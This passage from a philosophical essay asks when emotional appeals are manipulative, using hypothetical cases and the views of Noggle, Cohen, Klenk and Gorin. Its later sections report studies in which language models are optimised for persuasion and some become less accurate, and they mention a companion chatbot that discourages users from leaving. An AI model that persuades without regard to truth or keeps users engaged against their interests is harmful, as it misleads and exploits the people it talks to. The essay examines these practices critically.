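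Noggle also thinks that friends, unlike strangers, have an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other, though he thinks it is wrong to manipulate strangers too. This may be why we expect a friend, but not a salesman, to remind us of what we are overlooking.

### One child or three million

The question is sharper for fundraisers, who often choose to show one victim out of millions. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect of this choice. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. In the first study, people gave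 an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

The researchers tried to remove this difference by telling some participants that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. These participants gave about the same in response to either letter, but only because they gave less to Rokia ($1.36) than participants who were not told this, and hardly any more in response to the statistics ($1.26). In another study, a letter with both Rokia and the statistics raised $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone.

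This is a problem for the view that a fuller picture always leads to a more fitting response. The three million are a reason to be more concerned about the famine, but mentioning them made people less generous. Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, so the results show that people are inconsistent, but not whether they care too much about the one child or too little about the many. Whether the photograph alone misleads a donor depends on what she is deciding. If she is deciding whether to give to famine relief at all, the missing millions would only strengthen the case for giving. If she is choosing between sponsoring one child and paying for a grain store that would feed a village, a letter that shows only the child hides that the choice is between helping one person and helping many.

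But the effect is now in doubt. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated and extended the study and found no support for the effect. They estimated that the choice of victim explained none of the variation in donations, or 0.3% at most. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry lists no other replication. Maier and colleagues used hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues used real money, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. According to Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues reports that the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments. Even in the first of the original studies, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics.

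A meta-analysis summarised in Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers* (2026) put the effect of a single identified victim at a tenth of a standard deviation. If donations varied as much as in the first study, that would be about 20 cents. Raiyan found an effect roughly twice as large in 16 language models asked to allocate money, though it varied a great deal between models and reversed in those specialised for reasoning. So a model that advises a donor might give one child's story too much weight even if the donor wouldn't.

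A fundraiser therefore can't count on a photograph of one person to raise much more money than a statistic. The evidence bears less directly on Simon, because he talks to his sister every evening about their own father, while these participants read one letter about strangers. If acting manipulatively depends on what one attempts, as Noggle thinks, a fundraiser who tries to distort donors' view of a choice does something wrong even if the photograph has no effect.

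### Can the target supply the missing emotions?

Simon can still reply that Helen is an adult who knows about the falls and is free to worry about them without his help. This is often a good defence. Nobody complains that a travel poster leaves out the mosquitoes, because people thinking of going can remember them or find out about them, and have plenty of time to do it. The defence is weaker when any of these conditions is missing.

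Suppose Simon stayed with their father in August, found one morning that the gas had been left on, and didn't tell Helen. She can't worry about it if she doesn't know it happened. His silence is much like the charity's silence about its overheads.

Even if she knows everything, she has to notice what she is overlooking, and guilt affects what she notices. On de Sousa's view, an emotion limits the information that might have made her question it. She may notice what she has missed after a weekend away, or when a nurse asks how her father gets to the bathroom at night. If Simon rings an hour before the home needs her answer, she probably won't.

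Thinking harder may not be enough either. In their last study, Small and colleagues had people either do arithmetic or write down what they felt about words like "baby" before reading the letter. Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but neither exercise changed what people gave in response to the statistics. The researchers concluded that deliberation can undo a feeling more easily than it can produce one that doesn't arise by itself. If so, Helen might reason her way out of some of her guilt without becoming any more worried. But the failed replication is a reason for caution, and the researchers also mention evidence that deliberation can sometimes generate feeling.

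Relief may be the hardest of the four emotions for Helen to supply. Once she feels guilty about her father, the thought of a full night's sleep is likely to seem selfish, and she may conclude that she shouldn't feel relieved. That would be the moralistic fallacy, because even if enjoying the thought were selfish, the nights would still be exhausting and their end would still be a relief. Simon doesn't have to argue with her about it, because she will probably dismiss the relief herself as long as he keeps her feeling guilty.

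## Can an appeal be manipulative when the emotion it arouses fits?

Simon at least made Helen feel guilty about the decision she was making, whereas Noggle's Jack makes Jill anxious about something else. He reminds her about the layoffs to get his way about the holidays. We can assume her anxiety is no stronger than the danger merits, and he hasn't told her anything false, or even anything new. If emotional manipulation always meant arousing an emotion that doesn't fit, Jack wouldn't be manipulating Jill, and hardly anyone would accept that.

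The problem is that the layoffs have no bearing on the holidays. An obvious fix is to add a relevance condition, so that an honest appeal must arouse a fitting emotion about something relevant to the choice. Noggle's norm for salience is already much like this.

Jack's reminder could work in more than one way, though. Jill might start to treat her worries about money as a reason to visit his parents. Or she might see that they aren't a reason to visit, but be too worn out to go on arguing. Noggle seems to have this second possibility in mind when he says the anxiety might let Jack "bully" her into agreeing. If so, she gives the layoffs no weight in the choice, so she can't be giving them too much. They just take up the attention she needs for the argument.

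Suppose that Jill's parents live abroad and the flights cost £1,200, while Jack's live an hour's drive away. The layoffs are then a good reason to be careful with money, and Jack can mention them without manipulating her. But he might bring them up at midnight, dwell on how old she would look to a new employer, and drop the subject the moment she gives in. In both conversations she is anxious about the layoffs, and in both the layoffs are relevant. To fault the midnight conversation, we have to look at what he chose to say about them and how he expected it to affect her.

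### A threat the persuader will carry out

Marta has been offered a better job in another city. Her friend Leo doesn't want her to go, and he tells her that if she does, he will never speak to her again. Marta is afraid of losing him, and her fear fits, because she will lose him if she goes. She has good evidence that he means it, since he has dropped other friends for less. Her fear also meets the relevance condition, since the loss would follow directly from taking the job.

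People call this emotional blackmail, and they usually think it is manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any account that treats manipulation as a kind of trickery has trouble explaining why, because Leo hasn't tricked Marta and it isn't clear that he has put her in any faulty state of mind. The norm-deviation account, which is one of these, could explain why Hansel's sulking was manipulative, because Gretel ended up giving Hansel's wishes more weight than they deserved. But Marta just doesn't want to lose Leo, and she may give his wishes no weight at all.

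The fear itself is not what makes Leo's remark objectionable either. Another friend might frighten Marta just as much by telling her that the two of them will probably drift apart if she moves. That friend would be sorry if this happened and is only predicting it, whereas Leo has decided to make it happen unless he gets his way.

Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation, or one variety of it, as pressure that falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug takes it because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist it. Leo's threat is weaker than that. It is harder to say where manipulative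 pressure begins, because a colleague who will be slightly disappointed if you miss her leaving drinks also puts pressure on you. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the persuader aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. On his view, it matters whether Leo is counting on Marta's dread of being abandoned or just telling her his terms.

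A defender of the fit test could say that Leo has changed Marta's situation without interfering with her mind. Before he spoke, she could have had both the job and the friend, and now she can't. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for interference with what goes on inside a person. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that emotional blackmail seems to tamper with someone's psychology at least as directly as Iago does when he leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. This seems right, since Leo changes Marta's options only because of how he expects her to feel about the change.

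### Making the emotion fit

Leo makes Marta's fear fitting by creating the danger, and persuaders can do the same with other emotions. One example of a manipulative tactic in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is doing someone a small favour before asking for something, so that she feels obliged to agree.

Gordon wants to build an extension that will block most of the light to his neighbour Ana's kitchen. Two months before he applies for permission, he starts clearing the snow from her path. He mends her gate and brings her soup when she has flu, though she hasn't asked for any of it. When the planning notice arrives, Ana feels too grateful to object.

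If gratitude is a response to goodwill, perhaps Ana's doesn't fit, because Gordon was only trying to keep her from objecting. In that case she is wrong about his motives and the fit test works. But he might also be fond of her, or tell her cheerfully over the soup that he hopes she will remember it. Then some gratitude does seem to be due. It is also relevant to whether she should object, because gratitude gives people a reason to return favours, and not objecting would be a favour. The remaining complaints are that Ana would lose years of daylight in return for some soup and a gate, and that she never agreed to the exchange.

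The burglar alarm seller could manufacture fit more drastically by paying someone to burgle two houses in a street, instead of frightening people there with an actor in a mask. The neighbours' fear would then be proportionate, well supported by evidence and relevant to buying an alarm. He would meet the persuader-relative standard as well as the objective one, because he knows the burglaries are real. He has clearly done wrong, but he has also deceived his customers, who think they need protection from a stranger. If he told them the truth and asked them to buy anyway, he would be running a protection racket, which is coercion. So the extreme cases of manufactured fit tend to involve some other wrong that we already recognise, which makes them easier to classify than Gordon's cheerful soup.

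Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes psychological manipulation, which influences someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances so that the manipulator gets what he wants. He uses an example from Rudinow in which a man asks a psychiatric clinic for a bed and the admitting officer refuses. The man says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and suggest keeping him overnight, and he gets his bed. The police believe he is in danger, but the officer, who heard the plan, need not believe anything false. The man has arranged things so that admitting him is the officer's only real option.

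In 1996, Noggle hesitated to call this manipulation, and compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. By 2021 he thought the word aptly described both what the man did to the officer and what he did to the police. Gordon's case falls between herding and riding. He changes the facts about what Ana owes him, as a herder might close a gate, but he does it to change how she feels.

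### The right anger for the wrong reason

In a hypothetical case, Ruth knows that Colin cancelled their dinner to go to a party, but she is making excuses for him, as usual, and is about to lend him money. Judith slips her a drug that makes people furious with whoever is mentioned next, then mentions Colin. Ruth becomes exactly as angry as he deserves and decides not to lend him anything.

Ruth's anger fits in kind and strength, she has the evidence to support it, and it is relevant to the loan. Judith knows what Colin did, so the anger doesn't fit by accident, as Othello's jealousy would if Iago turned out to be right about Desdemona without knowing it. But Colin's going to the party plays no part in making Ruth angry, since she would have been furious with the dentist if Judith had mentioned the dentist instead.

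On Noggle's 1996 account, Judith doesn't act manipulatively when she drugs Ruth, because she is moving Ruth's anger towards what the situation merits. Noggle would presumably treat the drug like the conditioning in behaviour therapy, although a patient has usually asked for help and Ruth hasn't. He can still say that drugging her is wrong, because he allows that an influence can be objectionable without being manipulative.

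Sophie Gibert goes further. She argues that manipulation is never wrong simply as manipulation, but only because it infringes some other right. Ruth presumably has a right not to have her wine drugged. But Judith could get a similar result by waiting until Ruth was hungry and short of sleep and mentioning Colin then. This still seems underhand, and it is much harder to name the right that it infringes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibert's view requires every clear case of wrongful manipulation to infringe a right that we have independent reason to believe in.

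Another repair is to add a condition on how the emotion arises. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulating someone involves intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Ruth is right to keep her money, but she keeps it because of what was in the wine.

Renzo also insists that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to reason instead of bypassing it. So whether Judith manipulates Ruth depends on how the drug works. If Ruth takes the force of her anger as a sign of how badly Colin has behaved, and refuses the loan on that basis, Judith has used Ruth's reasoning against her. If the drug simply made Ruth tear up the cheque, it would bypass her reasoning, and this would not be manipulation on Renzo's account.

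The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of a reason, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones, and that we can't assess such an account until we know which one it uses. The phrase "the wrong reason" also needs care. A man might give up smoking because his wife keeps mentioning his yellow teeth, though the risk of lung cancer is a far better reason. His embarrassment fits, and it would be harsh to say she manipulated him, since yellow teeth are a real, if minor, drawback of smoking. The drug, by contrast, isn't a reason of any sort. Renzo's account also doesn't obviously cover Leo. The prospect of losing a friend is a genuine reason for Marta to stay, and she may be responding to it adequately.

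### Giving in against your better judgment

Noggle's more recent theory, the Mistake Account, offers an answer about Leo. He set it out in a 2025 book and summarises it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On this theory, manipulation influences people by getting them to make a mistake. The mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind when the manipulator uses trickery, and an *akratic* (weak-willed) choice, in which the person acts against her own judgment of what is best, when he uses pressure.

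Marta may think the job is worth more to her than a friend who would treat her like this. But when she sits down to sign the contract, she imagines Leo's silence and can't do it. Her fear fits the loss, and she is right about how likely the loss is and how much she would mind it. Her mistake is turning down the job. This idea comes from the 1996 account's discussion of temptation.

The Mistake Account can also handle Jill if she gives in out of exhaustion while still thinking it is her parents' turn. It covers Ana if she thinks soup can buy daylight, or if she knows it can't but is too embarrassed to face Gordon. The drugged Ruth is harder, because her emotion and her decision are both right. Noggle suggests that the theory can also be stated in terms of tracking reasons. Ruth's anger doesn't track any reason, so that may be her mistake.

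Shlomo Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* offers a rival to Noggle's theory and questions whether manipulative pressure works through weakness of will. Some cases support his doubt. Marta might calmly conclude that she would rather have Leo than the job. She then makes no mistake by staying, so Noggle's theory seems to imply that Leo's pressure wasn't manipulative, although he used the same words for the same purpose. Similarly, the parents of the teenager who nags for a phone might decide that peace in the house is worth the money. They could be right about that and still say that she manipulated them.

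Noggle could return to his earlier view that an attempt is enough for manipulation. This helps with Leo if he was hoping that Marta would weaken. It doesn't help much with the teenager, who doesn't care whether her parents give in out of weakness or because they decide that complying is worth it. He could also say that pressure is a mild form of coercion when it gives someone a good enough reason to comply. This would preserve his theory, but a lot of nagging would then count as coercion.

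Another doubt concerns Noggle's view that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. People often feel violated by a manipulator, and Noggle acknowledges that the theory may not adequately explain this. If Marta had turned down the job out of timidity, without hearing from Leo, she would have made the same mistake and would probably regret it, but she would have nobody to feel violated by. One could rightly reply that causing someone's mistake is worse than allowing it, but this suggests that much of the wrong lies in how Leo treats Marta, and only some of it in the mistake.

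The dispute continues. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, introduces a debate in which Noggle and Cohen each present a view and respond to the other's. De Marco and Davies scheduled the debate for September 2026, with comments from four other authors to follow in March 2027.

### Unfitting emotions that nobody minds

In a horror film, a girl creeps down to the cellar, and the audience jumps when something crashes behind her. It turns out to be the cat. Fear of a cat doesn't fit even the facts of the film, whereas pity for Desdemona fits the facts of the play. The director knows this and frightens people anyway, so on Noggle's 1996 account he appears to be acting manipulatively, even though the audience has paid to be frightened.

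A poker player with a poor hand might sit up and look pleased so that the others will be afraid to bet against him. Their fear is unfitting and affects a decision about money, but they have no complaint, because bluffing is part of the game. If he brought up one player's sick child to distract her, she would have a complaint, even though her worry would be fitting.

We could say that bluffing at poker and frightening film audiences aren't manipulation, or that they are harmless manipulation. Many philosophers, including Marcia Baron, have held that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the case against it. In the film and the poker game, something defeats that case, so the influence isn't wrong at all. By contrast, when an FBI interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb, the lives he saves outweigh the wrong, but he should still have used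 an honest method if one would have worked.

Consolation is closer to ordinary persuasion. Dan has agreed to an operation that kills one patient in fifty. As he waits for it, his fear is about as strong as the risk merits, until a nurse gets him talking about his allotment and he becomes almost cheerful. If she had done this to get him to sign the consent form, we would be suspicious. As it is, she seems merely kind. Peet and Pitcovski could say that Dan makes no mistake, since he no longer has the danger in mind. On a stricter view, his fear is now too weak, but no decision he still has to make depends on it.

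But that can't be the whole explanation. Peter had nothing to decide either, yet Paul manipulated him by making him angry with Mary over the picnic. The nurse's influence leaves Dan better off by his own standards, while Paul's threatens a friendship that Peter values. In judging these cases, we seem to consider the target's interests and wishes as well as whether the emotion fits.

### Cohen's cluster

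Cohen would probably say that the nurse does manipulate Dan, and that there is nothing wrong with it. He counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go better as manipulation, and he thinks people do this kind of thing constantly. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that none of the features that are supposed to make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also describes manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when reasoning with them would be useless or make matters worse.

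He doesn't think that a definition could settle which influences are manipulative. In the 1990s, Felicia Ackerman argued that no single feature is either necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Cohen develops this into the view that manipulation is a cluster concept, so that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples. He thinks that to see something as manipulation is to see the manipulator as operating a person like a mechanism. Noggle's levers are a similar image, but for Cohen the metaphor is part of the concept itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that make it apt are:

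- an intention to influence someone in this mechanical way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the target doesn't want
- a departure from what we would expect in the situation.

Jack has nearly all of these features. He plays on a worry he knows Jill has, for a purpose he would hardly admit to, and she doesn't expect it from her partner. Leo is open about what he wants, but he has most of the other features to a high degree. The nurse works on Dan's state of mind, but he welcomes the effect and would expect it of a good nurse. The poker player hides his intentions, as everyone at the table expects him to. Gordon is in the middle, which may be why people would disagree about him.

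Cohen's list doesn't include fit. An unfitting emotion will often be an effect that the target doesn't want, or a sign that somebody has exploited a vulnerability, but on his view the lack of fit isn't what makes an appeal manipulative. He can therefore accept all the cases in which a manipulative appeal arouses a fitting emotion or a non-manipulative appeal arouses an unfitting one. The drawback is that the list doesn't specify how much each feature counts. If Ana thinks that Gordon manipulated her and he thinks that he was just being a good neighbour, they could agree about every feature and still have no way to settle who is right.

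Noggle resists Cohen's claim that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people who call an influence manipulative usually mean it as a criticism. Cohen replies that manipulation only seems bad because we think of the worst examples. They may partly be talking about different things, since Cohen applies the word to many influences that most people wouldn't complain about.

Anne Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics we often don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can identify the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In Ana's case, that feature is a debt she never agreed to take on. She can decide whether the debt obliges her to put up with a dark kitchen without deciding whether Gordon manipulated her, and she can still be grateful for the soup.

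## Does it matter why the persuader arouses the emotion?

Gordon had to guess that soup would soften Ana, but Priya, who raises money for a charity that digs wells, can test her appeals. An agency writes ten versions of an email for her, she sends each version to 2,000 supporters, and the one that raises the most money goes to the other 400,000. The winning email is about Sami, a six-year-old who keeps falling ill because his village drinks from a ditch. His story is true, the donations will pay for a well in his village, and readers feel about as much pity as his situation merits.

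Their pity fits in kind and strength, is relevant to their choice, and comes from what has happened to Sami, not from a drug. But Priya chose the email only because it raised the most money. She never asked whether any of the ten stories was true, and if the email that raised the most had been about a child the agency invented, she would have sent it. This isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 persuader-relative standard, because a manipulator has to think that the emotion is wrong for the target, and Priya has no opinion about that. Some philosophers think her lack of an opinion is the problem.

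### Choosing an emotion for its effect

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation is negligent influence. A manipulator, unlike a persuader, doesn't care whether you change your mind because you see good reasons to. He may offer you good reasons if they are the most effective method, but he would switch to flattery if it worked better. Honest influence can include more than argument. Klenk says that a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons to someone, if it makes her more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises the reason. Sami's story may well do this for donors, but on Klenk's view Priya still manipulates them, because she didn't care whether it would reveal reasons to them.

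In one of his cases, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents' outrage to put off undecided voters. Their anger is fitting, and he may know that, so it is hard to say that he is leading them astray. Klenk can say that the politician manipulates them because he chose the remarks to cause anger that would be useful to him.

Moti Gorin's account is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the temperature did. Similarly, an appeal tracks reasons if the persuader would have made a different one had the target's reasons been different. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss Gorin's example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives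 them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The voters reasoned well, but she would presumably have argued just as hard for something worthless if they had wanted that.

I doubt this example shows as much as Gorin needs. If the politician protects the environment once she is in office, the voters get what they had good reason to vote for, and it isn't clear what they could complain about. If she abandons the issue, they can complain that she misled them about what she would do.

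The word "deliberately" also affects which accounts apply to Priya. If it never occurred to her that a story might be false, Klenk's account applies to her but Gorin's may not. If she knows that her procedure doesn't depend on whether the pity fits, and uses it anyway, both accounts apply.

The political theorist Keith Dowding asks how people should persuade each other in a democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions forbid appealing to reasons that the persuader does not accept and to emotions that the persuader does not share. This rule suits politics, where voters take a candidate's indignation as a sign of what she will do. It works less well elsewhere. After twenty years of reading about sick children, a fundraiser may no longer feel much pity, but she can still believe that the children deserve pity and write about them honestly. A doctor can warn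 a patient about his heart without feeling afraid herself. And if AI systems have no emotions, they would break the rule with every emotional appeal, even a gentle and accurate one.

We could relax the rule so that persuaders need only think the emotion fits, which is roughly how the encyclopedia interprets Dowding. But the relaxed rule is close to Noggle's persuader-relative standard, and the sincere racist who frightens his neighbour satisfies the relaxed rule. He also satisfies the original rule, because he shares the fear.

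### Would she have sent it anyway?

Klenk's and Gorin's accounts suggest a test of whether the persuader would have aroused the emotion even if it had not fitted. Suppose Judith knows that Colin cancelled dinner to go to a party, and tells Ruth to be furious with him. The anger fits. But Judith has wanted the friendship to end for years, and she would have said the same even if Colin had been at the hospital. By Noggle's 1996 standard she isn't manipulating Ruth, since she thinks the anger is right. But she fails the new test, and Ruth would probably be dismayed to learn Judith's motive.

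Taken literally, the test is unfair to people who make honest mistakes. When a mutual friend gave Judith false information about the party, Ruth's anger didn't fit and Judith aroused it, so Judith fails. We could instead ask what the persuader would have done if she had *known* that the emotion didn't fit. That clears the honest Judith, but it may clear Priya too. Although Priya never checked whether the child was real, she might, like most fundraisers, be horrified to learn that the agency had invented one, and withdraw the email at once.

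It seems better to ask whether the persuader's way of choosing an appeal would probably have ruled out an emotion that didn't fit. Asking a reliable friend where Colin was would usually do that. Ranking emails by how much money they raise would not, unless donors can spot the false stories themselves. On this test, negligence has roughly its everyday meaning of failing to take reasonable care. Klenk uses the word more narrowly, for not caring whether one's influence reveals reasons.

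Klenk's own test is also about the method of influence and not the emotion. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target, and he thinks manipulators wouldn't have. The two tests give different results for the Judith who drugged Ruth's wine. She would not have drugged it if Colin had been at the hospital, so she passes the test about fit. But the drug reveals no reasons to Ruth, and Judith used it anyway, so she fails Klenk's. His test therefore identifies a wrong that no test about fit would, even one about what the persuader would have done if the emotion had not been fitting.

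### Every persuader wants to succeed

One might object that everyone who makes an emotional appeal wants it to work. Sojourner Truth presumably chose her words for their effect on the audience in Akron, and a doctor who describes lung cancer wants her patient to stop smoking. If choosing an emotion for its effect is manipulative, Truth and the doctor both seem to be manipulators.

But wanting to succeed is fine, so long as that isn't the only thing that determines which appeal you make. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer needn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past. Similarly, Priya could read the ten emails, check the stories, throw out any that are false or overblown, and then test the rest. She would still send whichever raised the most money, but she would be choosing among emails that aroused a fitting emotion.

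This is a good answer, though such checks are less reliable than they look. Suppose that five of the ten emails exaggerate, that exaggeration raises more money, and that Priya's check catches four of the five. She then tests five honest emails and one exaggerated one, and the exaggerated one wins and goes to all 400,000 supporters.

The problem grows with the number of versions. If 2% of versions are exaggerated but pass her check, the chance of including at least one of them is about 18% with ten versions and about 87% with a hundred. A persuader who tests more versions therefore needs a better check, or a reason to think exaggeration doesn't help.

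### Careless but accurate

Another objection is that Priya's supporters have nothing to complain about. They read a true story, felt a fitting pity and paid for a well. Priya may be at fault if she was careless, but it is hard to see how her carelessness wronged them.

Klenk would agree that manipulating someone is not always wrong. He thinks lovers can manipulate each other harmlessly, and suggests that parents may quite often manipulate small children. He thinks it is wrong only where people owe each other persuasion instead. In Klenk (2022), *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he argues that someone can be manipulated without ending up with a false belief or an unfitting emotion. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain that he had come to a true belief in a bad way. For Klenk, someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and Iago's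 indifference to Othello's reasons is one such injustice.

Othello's complaint is convincing, but it may not be about carelessness, because Iago also hates him and is trying to ruin him. A better example would involve no malice, such as a doctor who prescribes whichever pill her patients say they like best. Even if yours happened to be the right one and you recovered, you could still reasonably be angry when you found out how she chose it, because you relied on her to check.

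Priya's supporters rely on her in much the same way, since few of them can visit Sami's village. So I think she wrongs them, though not seriously, and mostly because they trust the charity. We expect less of a stranger handing out leaflets, and he may wrong nobody if his leaflets are accurate by luck. The objection is also weaker when we are judging a practice rather than a single email. If Priya runs forty campaigns this way, some of them will probably arouse pity that doesn't fit, and a regulator would have good reason to object to the procedure before that happened.

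### Software that selects what persuades

Priya's procedure is easy to automate. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can write many replies and send the most persuasive, which it compares to picking the best speech from a team of speechwriters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built and tested systems of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted about political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

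For some of the chats, the researchers trained another model, a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, it picked the reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most from at least 12 candidates, or from 20 in the last experiment. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the reward model chose from roughly 84 to 140 candidates per conversation.

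The table shows how this and some other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points. The researchers used a language model to check the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open-source models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier chats (open-source models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
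| Instructing a model to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |
| Using a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting replies for persuasion made them a little less accurate, though training on persuasive conversations made them more accurate. With commercial models, the reward model increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. Telling a model to invent things didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. We would expect this pattern from disregard for the truth rather than from lying.

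To apply the test, we ask whether this way of choosing replies would have caught an emotion that didn't fit. The reward model scored replies only on how far they were likely to shift opinion, so it could have screened out unfitting appeals only if they were less persuasive, just as Priya's procedure works only if donors can spot false stories. The evidence suggests that people are bad at spotting falsehoods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These were factual claims, not emotions, but pity or fear that rests on a false claim usually doesn't fit.

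In practice, some of the care may come from elsewhere in the system. Across the three experiments in 2025, 81% of the claims made by the models that wrote the candidate replies were accurate. A company could also have another model reject false or alarmist replies before the reward model chose among the rest, much like Priya reading the emails first. That filter would have to be good, since there are about a hundred candidates per conversation.

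Most philosophers think that only something capable of intentions can manipulate, as Jongepier and Klenk note, and it is unclear whether software is. Klenk avoids this problem by focusing on the target's state of mind. He imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and says that whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong with it. We can also apply the test to the company that sets up the software, without deciding whether the software has intentions. If the company sets it up to maximise persuasion and ignores everything else, it has made the same choice as Priya.

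### Emotion and information

Neither study supports the common idea that AI persuades by playing on people's feelings. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some approaches that rely more on values and rapport did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which involves sympathetic listening and swapping personal stories. But the instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

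The 2026 study, which ran four experiments with 6,923 people, supports the same conclusion. AI systems that concentrated on information beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The AI systems lost this advantage when they had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut their factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who had relied on facts.

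The last of these experiments is the closest to Priya's case because it involved giving money to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

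The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because this strategy had worked in an earlier study. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion, but they also rated it higher on the six other persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have given high ratings on every technique. The researchers didn't randomly vary how emotional the appeal was, so we can't tell whether emotion contributed to the extra 14p.

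Informing people can also arouse their emotions. Frederick Douglass made British audiences angry by telling them one fact after another about slaveholders. An AI system that lists what dirty water does to children may arouse more pity than one that talks about heartbreak, and whether that pity is fitting depends on whether the list is true.

These experiments measured changes of opinion and donations, but a company might instead select for how long people keep using a product, as when a companion chatbot discourages users from leaving. Klenk mentions the systems that choose which videos and posts people see, and an experiment in which changes to Facebook's feed measurably influenced users' emotions. The same test applies to these systems. Suppose a feed shows Nadia a report of a burglary in her street because frightened people keep scrolling. Her fear fits, and she may be glad to know. But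 if the feed would have shown her a burglary on another continent for the same reason, her fear is very little evidence of how safe her street is.

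## Can a mood set by music or tone of voice fit anything?

Frank goes into a furniture shop to look at sofas. The shop is playing slow piano music, and after ten minutes he feels calm and rather pleased with everything. He buys a sofa for £1,800, £600 more than he meant to spend. Nobody has told him anything false, frightened him or made him feel guilty.

If we try to check whether Frank's feeling fits, we get stuck trying to name its object. He might be pleased with the sofa, but he was just as pleased with the lamps and the car park. He seems to be in a good mood, and a mood has no particular object that could merit it or fail to merit it. The same difficulty arises if a warm voice on the phone puts you at ease while you decide whether to renew your insurance.

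### What a mood might be about

*I Don't Feel like That* (Cassaghi 2024) lists several philosophers who think that a mood has a very general object, such as the whole world, everything, or things in general. On this view, gloom is mistaken if the world isn't as bleak as it feels. Uriah Kriegel's version allows for exceptions. He compares moods to sentences like "Dogs bark", which is true even though the African basenji yodels (Grzankowski and Textor 2022, *Moods*). Similarly, one good thing, such as a letter from a friend, wouldn't show that your gloom about things in general was mistaken.

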